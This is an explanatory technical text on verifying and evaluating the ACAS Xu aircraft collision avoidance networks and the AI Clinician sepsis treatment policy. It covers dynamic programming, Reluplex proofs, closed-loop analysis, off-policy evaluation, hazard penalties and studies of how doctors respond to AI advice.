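ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft that share airspace with airliners and private planes. Engineers described encounters between aircraft as an MDP, the model behind reinforcement learning. They then computed the best policy by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the possible outcomes, instead of learning it by trial and error. The mathematics is otherwise the same as for the learned drone policies, and researchers later compressed the result into neural networks. They have also verified and standardised ACAS Xu far more thoroughly than any of the systems in the previous two sections.

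Large passenger aircraft already carry an older system, TCAS, which the United States made compulsory after two mid-air collisions over California in 1978 and 1986. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate from simulations that TCAS cuts collision risk by a factor of about 8 when one of the two aircraft has it. But TCAS follows hand-written rules that produce many needless alerts in busy airspace, and changing one rule can affect collision risk in hard-to-predict ways. Its successor, ACAS X, replaces the rules with an optimised table. ACAS Xu is the version for uncrewed aircraft, many of which cannot climb or descend as fast as an airliner, so it can also order turns. Most research on neural networks for ACAS Xu concerns these turns.

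### States, advisories and costs

The part of the system that handles turns describes an encounter by seven quantities:

- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
- the direction of the intruder, measured from the aircraft's own heading
- the intruder's heading, measured in the same way
- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation, written τ
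- the previous advisory

Every second, the system gives one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means the aircraft needs no turn. The other four are a weak left or right turn, at 1.5° per second, and a strong left or right turn, at 3° per second.

The designers assign a cost to collisions and a much smaller cost to alerts, because a system that ordered a turn whenever another aircraft appeared would be safe but useless. Dynamic programming then gives each advisory a in each state s the score

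Q(s, a) = −c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

where c is the immediate cost, P is the probability of each next state s′, and the maximum is over the advisories a′ available there. The computation starts with the moment of collision, whose score is known, and moves back one second at a time.

Suppose two aircraft are on a collision course (the numbers here are invented, and the real table has many more states). Each second, they have a 10% chance of drifting off that course without an alert and a 50% chance of leaving it with an alert to turn. A collision scores −1,000 and each second of alert scores −1. With one second left, the score for no alert is 0.9 × −1,000 = −900, and the score for an alert to turn is −1 + 0.5 × −1,000 = −501. The calculation then uses the better score, −501, to compute the scores for two seconds left, and so on.

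| Seconds left | Score for no alert | Score for a turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −900 | −501 |
| 2 | −450.9 | −251.5 |
| 11 | −2.68 | −2.49 |
| 12 | −2.239 | −2.244 |

The best policy gives no alert until 11 seconds are left, then orders a turn. If the penalty for each second of alert were 10 instead of 1, the alert would come with 8 seconds left. The designers therefore control the timing of alerts only indirectly, by choosing the penalties. They can also penalize specific behaviors. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes a penalty for declaring the aircraft clear of conflict after an alert if the two straight flight paths still pass within 4,000 feet (1.2 km) of each other.

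The resulting policy is optimal only for the assumed costs and probabilities. If real intruders turn more often than the model predicts, the scores are wrong even if they are computed exactly.

In flight, the system looks up the score for each advisory and picks the advisory with the highest. Because sensors are imprecise, it looks up scores for several possible states and averages them, weighted by each state's probability. For example, suppose a state with a weight of 0.7 gives scores of −1 for no alert and −3 for a turn, and a state with a weight of 0.3 gives −20 and −4. The averages are −6.7 for no alert and −3.3 for a turn, so the system picks the turn, even though not alerting scores higher in the more likely state.

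### From one table to 45 networks

Dynamic programming produced a table of hundreds of gigabytes. The designers made the table 180 times smaller by removing grid points where the scores change smoothly. The remaining 120 million states, with five scores each, still took up more than 2 gigabytes. But Julian and colleagues wanted to use less than 120 megabytes so that the system could run on older certified computers.

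Julian and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce the scores. The best and second-best advisories often have nearly equal scores, so a tiny error can change a left-turn advisory to a right-turn one. This made an ordinary training error, the average squared difference, unsuitable, so they penalised the network more heavily for underestimating the score of the best advisory or overestimating that of any other. This raised the share of turn advisories that the network preserved from 72–74% to 90–94%.

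A single network needed only 2.4 megabytes but took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory. The team replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of τ. Only one network runs for each state, which made the system slightly faster than the table.

In 10 million simulated encounters, the first set of 45 networks had 25% more near mid-air collisions than the table. One cause was the penalty for declaring the aircraft clear too early, which made the scores jump between neighbouring states. Small networks represent such jumps badly. The team took the penalty out of the training data and added it back to the network's output. It also trained the networks to match the table's choices after the system's in-flight adjustments to the scores.

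| Version | Near collisions per 10 million encounters | Encounters with an alert | Encounters with a reversed turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 1,472 | 67.1% | 2.7% |
| First 45 networks | 1,846 | 56.7% | 4.8% |
| Final 45 networks | 1,451 | 65.1% | 3.1% |

The final networks were about as safe as the table. They had 21 fewer near collisions, but that difference is too small to show that they were safer. They also reversed the direction of a turn more often than the table did.

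### Proving properties with Reluplex

Simulations test only some of the possible inputs. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) developed Reluplex, a program that can prove statements about every input in a given range, and applied it to an early prototype of the 45 networks.

Each network has 300 hidden units called ReLUs (rectified linear units). A ReLU passes on its input if that is positive and outputs zero otherwise. If it were known which units were passing on their inputs, the whole network would reduce to a linear formula, which a standard method called simplex can check. A very small network shows how such a proof works. Let

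y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x)

and suppose the claim is that y never exceeds 2 when x is between −1 and 2. If only the first unit is active, y = x, which is at most 2. If only the second is active, y = 1 − x, which is also at most 2. If both are active, y = 1. They cannot both be inactive, because x would have to be below 0 and above 1 at once. These four cases prove the claim for infinitely many values of x.

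With 300 ReLU units there are 2³⁰⁰ cases, far too many to check one by one. Reluplex first solves the linear part of the problem, allowing a ReLU's output to be inconsistent with its input, and then repairs the inconsistencies. It splits the problem into two cases only when a unit has needed repair five times. Often, it had to split on only about 10% of the units.

One of the properties requires the score for "clear of conflict" never to exceed 1,500 when the intruder is at least 17 km away and flies at no more than 18 metres per second, while the aircraft flies at 349 metres per second or more. In these networks the lowest score marks the best advisory, the reverse of the table. Reluplex searches for a counterexample, meaning any distance, angles and speeds within these limits that give a score above 1,500. It proved that none exists for 41 of the 45 networks, which took about 110 hours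 of computation, and ran out of time on the other four.

The table shows this result and four others.

| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, slow intruder: score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 |
| Intruder close ahead and approaching: "clear of conflict" is never the best advisory | 42 | Proved for all |
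| Large vertical separation: a strong turn is never the best advisory | 1 | No answer |
| Large vertical separation after a weak left turn: the advisory is "clear of conflict" or weak left | 1 | Refuted |

Reluplex also proved the remaining five of the ten properties. The first two rows of the table show that proving a single property can guarantee little. In at least 31 networks, the score for "clear of conflict" always stays below the bound, yet for some inputs it is still the worst of the five scores. Katz and colleagues decided that this was acceptable, because the networks are meant to favour repeating the previous advisory. Refuting the property in the last row exposed a real error, an input for which the network disagreed with the lookup table, and the team planned to retrain that network.

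The proofs also have a technical weakness, because Reluplex uses ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. The program keeps the accumulated error small, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct answer. Later programs are faster, and researchers still use the 45 networks to compare them. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026), for example, computes bounds on the probability that a network violates a property.

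### Collisions in the closed loop

A Reluplex property concerns a single advisory, but whether two aircraft collide depends on a series of them. In the property about an approaching intruder, the two aircraft are between 457 and 549 metres apart and closing at 590 metres per second or more. They will meet in less than a second, and even a strong turn would move the aircraft only about 7 metres sideways in that time. The network's advisory is correct, but a turn advisory would have had to come much earlier to prevent the collision.

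Advisories can also cancel each other out. Suppose an intruder approaches head-on and the network's advisory alternates every second between a strong left turn and a strong right turn. Each turn is reasonable on its own, and neither breaks the rule against declaring the aircraft clear. At 200 metres per second, an aircraft that kept turning left would move 1.9 km sideways in 20 seconds, but one that alternated would move only about 105 metres. That is still a near mid-air collision under the usual limit of 500 feet (152 metres).

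The aircraft and its controller form a closed loop, because each advisory changes the aircraft's position, which determines the controller's next input. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed this loop for the prototype networks, assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every advisory immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Real encounters are harder, so a system that fails under these conditions has no general safety guarantee.

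Their method is a form of reachability analysis that runs backwards:

1. They divide all the near-collision states into about 1.27 million groups according to the positions, speeds and headings of the aircraft and the last advisory.
2. For each group, they calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. They round these earlier states to a grid, run the networks on them, and discard those in which the networks would have given a different advisory.
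4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until no earlier states are left, which proves that the group cannot occur, or until the aircraft are more than 18.5 km apart, where the system starts to operate. In that case they have found a path to a near collision.

The search usually found such a path in less than a minute. Because of the rounding, Bak and Tran replayed the paths on the original networks and also found near collisions there. In one, a slow aircraft began to turn as soon as a fast intruder came into range, but the intruder still reached it. In another, the aircraft was already moving away from the path of an intruder behind it, and the networks turned it back into that path. In a third, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the end, when the intruder's direction passed from −180° to 180°. These are the same direction but very different inputs to the network.

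Bak and Tran proved the system safe when the aircraft flies at 305 to 366 metres per second, but only if the system rounds its inputs to the grid. At 294 metres per second, just below that range, they found a near collision in the original networks. They did not analyse the original table, so their results do not show whether compression caused the failures.

Random simulation would have missed many of these cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters under the same ideal conditions. When the aircraft flew at the same altitude, each batch averaged 17 near collisions, all between a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. When their altitudes were converging, the average was 0.07, so about 93% of batches would contain none.

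### Encounter simulations and flight tests

Developers judge collision avoidance systems mainly by simulating millions of encounters, drawn from statistical models of how aircraft fly, and comparing the number of near collisions with and without the system. Bak and Tran point out that this comparison can hide collisions that the system causes. If a million encounters produce 1,000 near collisions without the system and 150 with it, the risk has fallen by 85%, even if the system's advisories caused 20 of the 150.

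Flight tests check parts that simulations can misrepresent, such as the sensors and the radio links between aircraft. NASA flew its first series at Edwards Air Force Base in California in November and December 2014 (Marston and Baca, 2015, *ACAS-Xu Initial Self-Separation Flight Tests*). Design World reports nine flights with 170 encounters. The aircraft flew on conflict courses without the offsets that earlier tests had added for safety. For the first time, an uncrewed aircraft responded automatically in coordination with the other aircraft. Even if the system resolved all 170 encounters, the rule of three would show only that its failure rate in such encounters is below about 1.8%. The simulated rate of near collisions is about 100 times lower than that, so the flights could not confirm it.

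More tests on large uncrewed aircraft followed, involving General Atomics and Northrop Grumman among others (AIN, *ACSS Among Teams Advancing Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aircraft*, 2017). NASA also studied the people who supervise these aircraft. Smith, Rorie and colleagues (2020) had 16 participants fly simulated aircraft with an early version of ACAS Xu and asked what they thought of the displays.

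### What the standard covers

In December 2020, RTCA, a US organisation that writes aviation standards, published *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)*, known as DO-386. The standard covers keeping a comfortable distance from other traffic and avoiding a collision if that fails. Its two volumes total 1,935 pages. The first sets performance requirements for the equipment, and the second specifies the algorithms for tracking other aircraft and choosing advisories. The European counterpart is ED-275. According to its text on GlobalSpec, a catalogue of engineering standards, the system went through hazard analysis, stress tests, and safety and operational validation.

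The standard uses lookup tables. Its algorithm volume, also on GlobalSpec, refers to optimised tables for both climbs and turns. The near collisions that Bak and Tran found therefore involved an experimental replacement, not the standardised system.

However, the tables remain too large for many aircraft. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, estimate that ACAS Xu needs at least 4 gigabytes of memory, while a current flight management computer has about 512 megabytes. So aircraft makers still have reason to want the networks, if regulators will accept them.

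### Regulators and learned components

Engineers build conventional aviation software from written requirements and trace each part of the program back to one of them. They cannot do this for the individual weights of a neural network. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) says in its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning that the safety of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". The US government report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) still finds uncertainty about how to certify them.

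The FAA distinguishes between learned systems that stay fixed in service, as the ACAS Xu networks would, and those that continue to learn. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, the agency warns that the latter may become less safe as they adapt and may need new regulations, such as repeated certification.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for evidence that a learned component behaves correctly in all the conditions it is designed for, including rare ones. Christensen and colleagues conclude that statistical tests alone cannot provide this evidence. A wrong advisory from ACAS Xu could be catastrophic, but they report that developers have so far shown that machine learning can meet conventional requirements for only some systems, none above the middle of aviation's five levels of criticality.

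Their own solution, called a Safety Net, combines a network with a small lookup table. The developers run the network on every grid point of the original table and store the correct advisory wherever the network's is wrong. In flight, the system checks the small table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. The best networks were right for at least 97% of the grid points. For turns, the combined system was almost 1,000 times smaller than the original table.

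The system then gives the same advisory as the table at every grid point. The network could still differ from the table between grid points, unless the system first rounds its inputs to the grid. Christensen and colleagues tested simplified open-source tables with fixed aircraft speeds, and the full tables are up to 10,000 times larger. A Safety Net also preserves any mistakes in the original table, so the table still needs its own closed-loop analysis.

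In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first proposal for AI in aviation, as Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. Unmanned Airspace reports that the first proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later. It would therefore apply to the ACAS Xu networks, which learn by copying a table, a form of supervised learning, but not to reinforcement learning policies like those of NavRL or Swift. EASA has also drafted technical guidance that includes reinforcement learning and aircraft operations with no person present.

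## The AI Clinician: fluids and vasopressors in sepsis

Engineers could test ACAS Xu in millions of simulated encounters because they know how aircraft move. Nobody has a comparably good simulator of a patient with sepsis, a severe infection that makes organs fail, so researchers both train and judge treatment policies on hospital records.

The best-known attempt is the AI Clinician, which researchers from Imperial College London, MIT and the company Philips published in 2018. It recommends doses of intravenous fluids, which refill the circulation, and vasopressors, which narrow the blood vessels to raise blood pressure. Too little of either can deprive the organs of blood. Too much fluid builds up in the body and damages organs, and too much vasopressor can cause bleeding or a stroke. Doctors' doses vary widely, so the records contain many different treatments for similar patients.

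### 750 patient states and 25 doses

The team trained the system on records from MIMIC-III, a public database from a teaching hospital in Boston. It selected 17,083 intensive care admissions with sepsis, cut up to 72 hours of each into four-hour steps, and built an MDP from them:

1. For each step, the team collected 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. A clustering program then sorted the steps into 750 groups of similar patients, which became the states.
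2. The team divided the doses of each drug into five levels, which gives 25 possible actions.
3. It estimated the transition probabilities by counting. If doctors gave a certain dose 50 times in one state and 20 of those patients were in a second state four hours later, the probability of that transition is 0.4.
4. A patient who was alive after 90 days earned a reward of +100, and one who had died earned −100. The discount factor was 0.99 per step.
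5. Dynamic programming found the dose with the highest expected reward in each state.

| Level | Fluids per four hours | Vasopressor, in micrograms per kg per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None |
| 2 | Up to 50 ml | Up to 0.08 |
| 3 | 50 to 180 ml | 0.08 to 0.22 |
| 4 | 180 to 530 ml | 0.22 to 0.45 |
| 5 | Over 530 ml | Over 0.45 |

The team excluded transitions that appeared fewer than five times, so the policy could recommend only treatments that doctors had given reasonably often. This was the system's only restriction on individual doses.

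The team then tested the policy on a second database, with 79,073 admissions to 128 other American intensive care units. On average, the policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors there had given. The doctors gave vasopressors 17% of the time, while the policy recommended them 30% of the time.

### Off-policy evaluation

The developers used the doctors' records to estimate how the new policy would have performed, giving more weight to patients whose treatment resembled what the policy would have chosen.

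Suppose doctors gave dose A to 80 of 100 patients, of whom 60 survived, and dose B to the other 20, of whom 18 survived. A new policy would give A to 40% of patients and B to 60%. Each patient on A gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and each patient on B gets 0.6/0.2 = 3. The weighted number of survivors is 0.5 × 60 + 3 × 18 = 84, so the estimated survival rate under the new policy is 84%, compared with 78% under the doctors.

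When treatment consists of many decisions, the weight of a patient is the product of these ratios over all the steps:

w = π₁(a₁|s₁)/π₀(a₁|s₁) × π₁(a₂|s₂)/π₀(a₂|s₂) × …

Here π₁ is the probability that the new policy gives the recorded dose a in state s, and π₀ is the probability that the doctors give it. The AI Clinician's developers used weighted importance sampling, which divides the weighted sum of the returns by the sum of the weights. This makes the estimate more stable but adds some bias.

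The estimate of 84% is correct only if the patients on the two doses were otherwise alike. Suppose the dose has no effect, and that 95% of mild cases and 70% of severe cases survive. If 16 of the 20 patients on B were mild cases but only 16 of the 80 on A were, the records would contain the same numbers of survivors, but the true survival rate under any policy would be 78%. An evaluator who didn't know how ill each patient was would wrongly conclude that dose B saves lives. This problem is called confounding, and an evaluator who does know can correct for it by calculating the weights separately for mild and severe cases.

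### Why few patients count

A policy that always gives one recommended dose assigns that dose a probability of 1 and every other dose a probability of 0, so a single mismatch with the doctor's choice gives the patient a weight of zero. If doctors choose the recommended dose 30% of the time, independently at each step, the chance that ten steps all match is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. Among 17,000 admissions, the expected number of complete matches is 0.1. For a full 72-hour record, which has 18 steps, the chance of a complete match is one in 2.6 billion.

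The 30% figure is realistic. In the second database, patients received close to the recommended amount of fluid about 36% of the time, so the fluid and vasopressor doses could not both have matched the recommendations more often than that.

To avoid zero weights, the developers softened the policy for the evaluation, assuming that it gives the recommended dose 99% of the time and splits the remaining 1% evenly among the other 24 doses. The weights remain extremely unequal. For example, if doctors give the recommended dose 30% of the time and seven others 10% each, a match multiplies a patient's weight by 0.99/0.3 = 3.3 and a mismatch multiplies it by 0.0042. Each match in place of a mismatch therefore makes the weight about 800 times as large.

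The team used 3,417 Boston admissions to choose its final model. If each patient had ten steps, about five would match the policy eight times and 31 would match it seven times. Those five would have about 99% of the total weight. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is a standard measure of how many patients an estimate rests on, and here it is about 5. There is a 39% chance that at least one patient matches nine or ten times, and a single such patient would usually outweigh everyone else.

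Real data contain more complete matches than this calculation suggests, because matches are not independent. A stable patient who needs neither drug, for example, may match the policy throughout. But data from such patients show little about how to treat patients in danger.

An evaluator can rely less on the weights by adding a model that predicts outcomes. A doubly robust estimator combines the two. For a single decision it averages

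V̂(s) + w (R − Q̂(s, a))

over all patients, where Q̂ is the predicted outcome of the dose the patient received, V̂ is the predicted outcome under the new policy, and R is the actual outcome. In the example with two doses, suppose the model predicts survival of 75% on A, which is right, and 85% on B, which is 5 points too low. It then predicts 81% for the new policy. The correction for the 20 patients on B adds 3 × 20 × 0.05/100 = 0.03, which restores the estimate of 84%.

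The estimator is correct if either the model or the weights are correct, but unrecorded differences between patients can make both wrong. With many steps, the corrections still contain products of ratios, so if the model is poor, the estimate again depends on a few patients.

### The 2018 results

The developers trained 500 versions of the system on different random selections of the Boston data and kept the policy with the highest 95% lower bound on its estimated value. In the second database, this policy had a median estimated value of 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors' treatment. The safety claim was therefore that a cautious estimate of the policy's value exceeded a generous estimate of the doctors'.

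The policy's estimated value is suspiciously high. A survivor with a full 72-hour record earns 100 × 0.99¹⁷ = 84.3, because the reward arrives at the last of 18 steps, and a survivor with 14 steps earns 87.8. The middle half of the policy's estimates ran from 84.3 to 87.7, as one would expect if nearly all the weight fell on patients who survived. But 16.4% of the patients in this database died in hospital, and it is hard to believe that better doses of fluids and vasopressors would have saved almost all of them.

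Choosing the highest of 500 noisy estimates also favours models that scored well by chance, the same bias that affects the Tsinghua driving policy. Testing on the second database guards against this, but doesn't correct for confounding or a shortage of matching patients. To check how much their comparison depended on how they had modelled the doctors, the developers also kept the AI policy fixed and modelled the doctors' behaviour in 500 different ways. The lower bound for the policy exceeded the upper bound for the doctors in only 66.4% of them.

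Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* reports that the system matched or improved on the doctors' decisions 98% of the time. No doctor had yet treated a patient on its advice, so this figure depends on the same records and carries the same uncertainty. The announcement also mentions 96,000 patient records, but the system learned from only 13,666 of them. The rest were used to select and test it.

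### The critics and the developers' answers

In 2019, Jeter and colleagues criticised the AI Clinician, and Gottesman and colleagues published guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare. Gottesman had helped the AI Clinician's developers with their methods, and the developers' lead author co-wrote the guidelines. Besides the shortage of matching patients, the criticisms concern confounding, coarse states and a sparse reward.

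Confounding affects the most striking result of 2018, which doesn't use importance weights. Mortality was lowest among patients who had received the recommended doses, and it rose with the gap between actual and recommended doses. But sicker patients need more drugs and die more often. Mortality would therefore also be lowest among patients whose treatment matched a policy of never giving vasopressors, since most of them never needed the drug.

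The developers tried to reduce confounding by excluding patients from whom doctors had withdrawn treatment, because those doctors were no longer trying to keep the patient alive. In a later study, *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), Festor, Jia and colleagues, who include several of the developers, acknowledge that some dying patients will have remained in the data. They add that doctors sometimes have good reasons for unusual doses, for example to raise the blood pressure of a patient with a certain kind of brain haemorrhage.

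Dividing patients into more states would make those in each state more alike, but would leave fewer examples to learn from. The training records contain at most 246,000 four-hour steps, an average of 13 for each combination of state and dose. The developers chose 750 states using statistical criteria that balance these aims. These states are still coarse enough that a patient whose blood pressure is falling and one whose pressure is recovering could be in the same state and get the same recommendation. The developers checked that the time patients stay in a state follows the pattern an MDP predicts, but this doesn't show that the state includes everything that matters for treatment.

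The reward is sparse because each patient earns only one number, up to three months after the doses that it is supposed to judge. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, try to get more information from discharge summaries, the reports that doctors write when a patient leaves hospital. A language model reads each summary and scores the course of the illness from 1, for death after a rapid and possibly avoidable decline, to 5, for a good recovery. A second network then learns a reward for each state and dose, such that patients with higher scores tend to have higher total rewards R. The model for a pair of patients is

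P(patient i did better than j) = exp(Rᵢ)/(exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ))

so a patient whose total reward is 1 higher should have the better score 73% of the time.

Policies trained on this reward were associated with faster recovery from shock and more days without organ support, while estimated mortality was about the same as with a survival-based reward. The richer reward spreads credit over more doses but does not remove confounding, because a summary of a smooth recovery doesn't show whether the doses caused it.

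### Four hazards and a changed reward

The 2018 evaluation compared the policy's average performance with that of doctors. In 2022, Festor and colleagues tested whether it recommended obviously dangerous doses. Because doctors have no agreed standard for dosing in sepsis, expert clinicians defined four hazards over several rounds, two for giving too little and two for giving too much. The table shows how often each hazard could arise for patients in the Boston data, and how often doctors chose the hazardous dose. Blood pressure is mean arterial pressure, and central venous pressure roughly indicates how full the circulation is. Both are in millimetres of mercury.

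| Hazardous decision | Patient's condition | Decisions at risk | Doctors chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid | Blood pressure below 55 | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| Maximum vasopressor | Blood pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid | Blood pressure at most 55, central venous pressure at most 5 | 661 | 53.8% |
| Maximum fluid | Blood pressure at least 75, central venous pressure at least 15, over 10 litres of fluid retained | 9,409 | 37.4% |

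Doctors made 21,489 hazardous decisions, 2.2% of the total. The original AI Clinician would have made 20,079. It did better than the doctors on three of the hazards. The difference in the third row of the table was not statistically significant.

The team then retrained the system with a 30-point penalty for each hazardous decision, having chosen the figure by trial and error. The retrained version would have made 18,929 hazardous decisions, 12% fewer than the doctors and 6% fewer than the original.

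This is a small improvement, given that the designers knew exactly which decisions they wanted the system to avoid. A penalty makes a hazardous dose less attractive but does not rule it out. On the 2018 scale, survival and death are 200 points apart, so a policy would still choose a hazardous dose if the dose was estimated to raise the chance of survival by more than about 15 percentage points. Each hazard is defined by a simple rule, so a safety filter that applied the four rules to every recommendation could have blocked all the hazardous ones.

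The doctors' record also raises doubts about the definitions of unsafe decisions. If doctors left a blood pressure below 55 untreated in over half of cases, either treatment in Boston was very poor or many of these decisions were reasonable. Festor and colleagues found that such patients tended to be less ill in other respects, and suggest that their doctors may have chosen to tolerate the low pressure. The researchers did not examine whether patients did worse after a decision labelled unsafe. The study therefore shows that the system follows these four rules slightly more often than doctors do, but not how much harm that would prevent.

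An off-policy evaluation suggested that making the policy safer only slightly reduced its performance. The estimated value was 90 for the retrained policy and 99.5 for the original, against 0 for the doctors. These numbers are hard to interpret because, on the 2018 scale, a value of 0 would mean that about half of the doctors' patients died, but only 18.9% of the Boston patients in the 2018 study died within 90 days. Festor and colleagues warn that such estimates depend directly on the choice of reward.

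### How doctors respond to the advice

The AI Clinician only makes recommendations, so the doctor who reads them is its fallback. How well this works depends on whether doctors reject bad advice and accept good advice.

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), 24 intensive care clinicians treated real patient cases on a screen using a version of the system that explained its recommendations. According to HealthITAnalytics' *AI May Improve Clinician Decision-Making Within ICUs*, some clinicians ignored the advice, some relied on it, some considered it before deciding, and some negotiated with it, for example by adopting only part of a recommendation. The final dose can therefore differ from what either the policy or the clinician would have chosen alone, and evaluating the policy by itself does not assess such doses.

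Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested how doctors respond to dangerous advice. They put 38 doctors, one at a time, in a simulated ward with a mannequin, working monitors and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor prescribed fluids and a vasopressor for six patients, saw a recommendation for each, and could then change the prescription. The doctors also said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. The researchers wrote all the recommendations and made two of the six unsafe, with far too much or too little of a drug.

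The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations. The figure in the study's summary is 92%, which also includes cases in which the doctor asked for a second opinion. Including them is reasonable if a senior colleague is always available, but one may not be available at night.

The doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. If 1 in 100 of a system's recommendations were unsafe, then out of 10,000, doctors would let 17 unsafe ones through and block about 2,900 safe ones. Supervision would prevent most of the harm but also remove much of the system's intended benefit.

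Even a doctor who rejects a recommendation may move towards it. The researchers measured influence as

(final dose − first dose)/(recommended dose − first dose)

A doctor who first prescribes 0.10, sees a recommendation of 0.30 and settles on 0.15 has an influence score of 0.25. Scores did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. But because unsafe recommendations are further from what doctors would normally give, the same score can mean a larger change in dose. The average vasopressor dose shifted by 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice.

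Explanations did not seem to help the doctors recognise danger. The 19 of 38 doctors whose eye-tracking glasses worked looked at the system's screen 37% more often when its advice was unsafe. But they did not look more at the explanations, or go back to the patient's chart and monitor to find out what was wrong. When the nurse argued for an unsafe recommendation, two junior doctors changed their minds and accepted it.

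In practice, doctors could well miss a larger share of errors than they did in this experiment. The unsafe doses were extreme, the doctors had no time pressure, and they knew that nobody had yet tested the system on live patients. A dose that is only slightly too low is harder to notice and can still do harm if it is repeated every four hours.

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, studied less obvious errors. In the records of 6,928 patients, their AI system improved on the original doctors' decisions overall, but its recommendations were significantly worse in complex cases. They then gave 228 American critical care physicians six complex decisions with this imperfect advice. Physicians who saw a plain recommendation chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 31.8% if they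 had always followed the system. With a less prescriptive form of advice, physicians chose the best treatment in 42.9% of decisions.

The physicians clearly improved on poor advice, and the researchers think a definite recommendation prompted them to reconsider their judgement. These percentages compare kinds of advice, so they don't show how well the physicians would have done without any system. They also depend on knowing which treatment was best, which is the question the AI Clinician was built to answer.

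### The silent-mode evaluation

The next step after simulation was to run the AI Clinician on current British patients without showing its advice to the doctors treating them. Imperial College London's study protocol, *AI Clinician XP1* (2022), describes a plan to do this in four intensive care units in two hospital groups. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* dates the ethics committee's opinion to January 2022 and gives a planned duration of about 19 months.

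Senior doctors who are not treating the patient act as evaluators. According to the registry entry for the trial, NCT05287477, Imperial College London's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, the study records:

- how much of the data that the system needs is available around the clock
- how long the system takes to respond, and how often it freezes or drops out
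- the doses that patients actually receive
- the doses that each evaluator would give before and after seeing the system's recommendation
- the evaluator's rating of each recommendation, on a five-point scale from "certainly too low" to "certainly too high"
- organ function and deaths

The first two measures are valuable because the 2018 study could not test them. Its records listed laboratory results under the time the blood was drawn, so the system sometimes had results that the doctors were still waiting for. In a working hospital, the system also has to wait for the laboratory to report them.

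Evaluators' ratings can help identify absurd recommendations, but they are a poor measure of benefit. If an evaluator rates a recommended dose as too high, either the system has made a mistake or it has found a better treatment than the usual one. Death rates in silent mode cannot show which is true, because the system's recommendations do not affect the patients' treatment.

The planned enrolment is 15 patients. Even if the system gave no dangerous advice for any of them, the true proportion of patients for whom it gives such advice could be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. Imperial's registry entry also mentions an estimate that the system could achieve a 10% relative reduction in deaths, much smaller than the 2018 evaluation implied. To have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of that size, from 16.4% to 14.8% hospital mortality, a randomised trial would need about 7,700 patients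 in each group.

The registry entry lists the study as still recruiting and includes no results. One copy of the entry, under Imperial College London's name, gives the study's status as unknown. The entry for the college's planned follow-up, *AI Clinician XP2*, describes the silent-mode study in the past tense and states that it allowed the team to check the system's safety, but gives no figures. According to the same entry, the evaluators saw batches of patient data while off duty, which tests the recommendations but is a less demanding test of the live connection to the hospital's records.

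The follow-up would run the system in real time at the bedside in the same two hospital groups, with 64 participants, including patients and doctors. It has not started enrolling. Eight years after the AI Clinician was published, there is still no published evidence of how it affects real patients. Researchers who developed a rule for when to start vasopressin, another vasopressor, also had to judge it from past records.

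### Filtering doses by guideline

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Zhang and Mi, 2026) limits what a sepsis policy may do by combining constrained training with a safety filter. It derives four constraints from the 2021 guidelines of the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, an international body that publishes treatment recommendations.

The paper's training method is a form of offline reinforcement learning designed to avoid relying on guesses about doses that the records don't contain. A Lagrange multiplier adds a penalty for breaking the constraints. The resulting policy still broke them in 22.88% of decisions, the lowest rate among the methods compared. Adding the filter reduced violations to 0.41%, a fall of 98.2%, although the paper gives the reduction as 97.2%.

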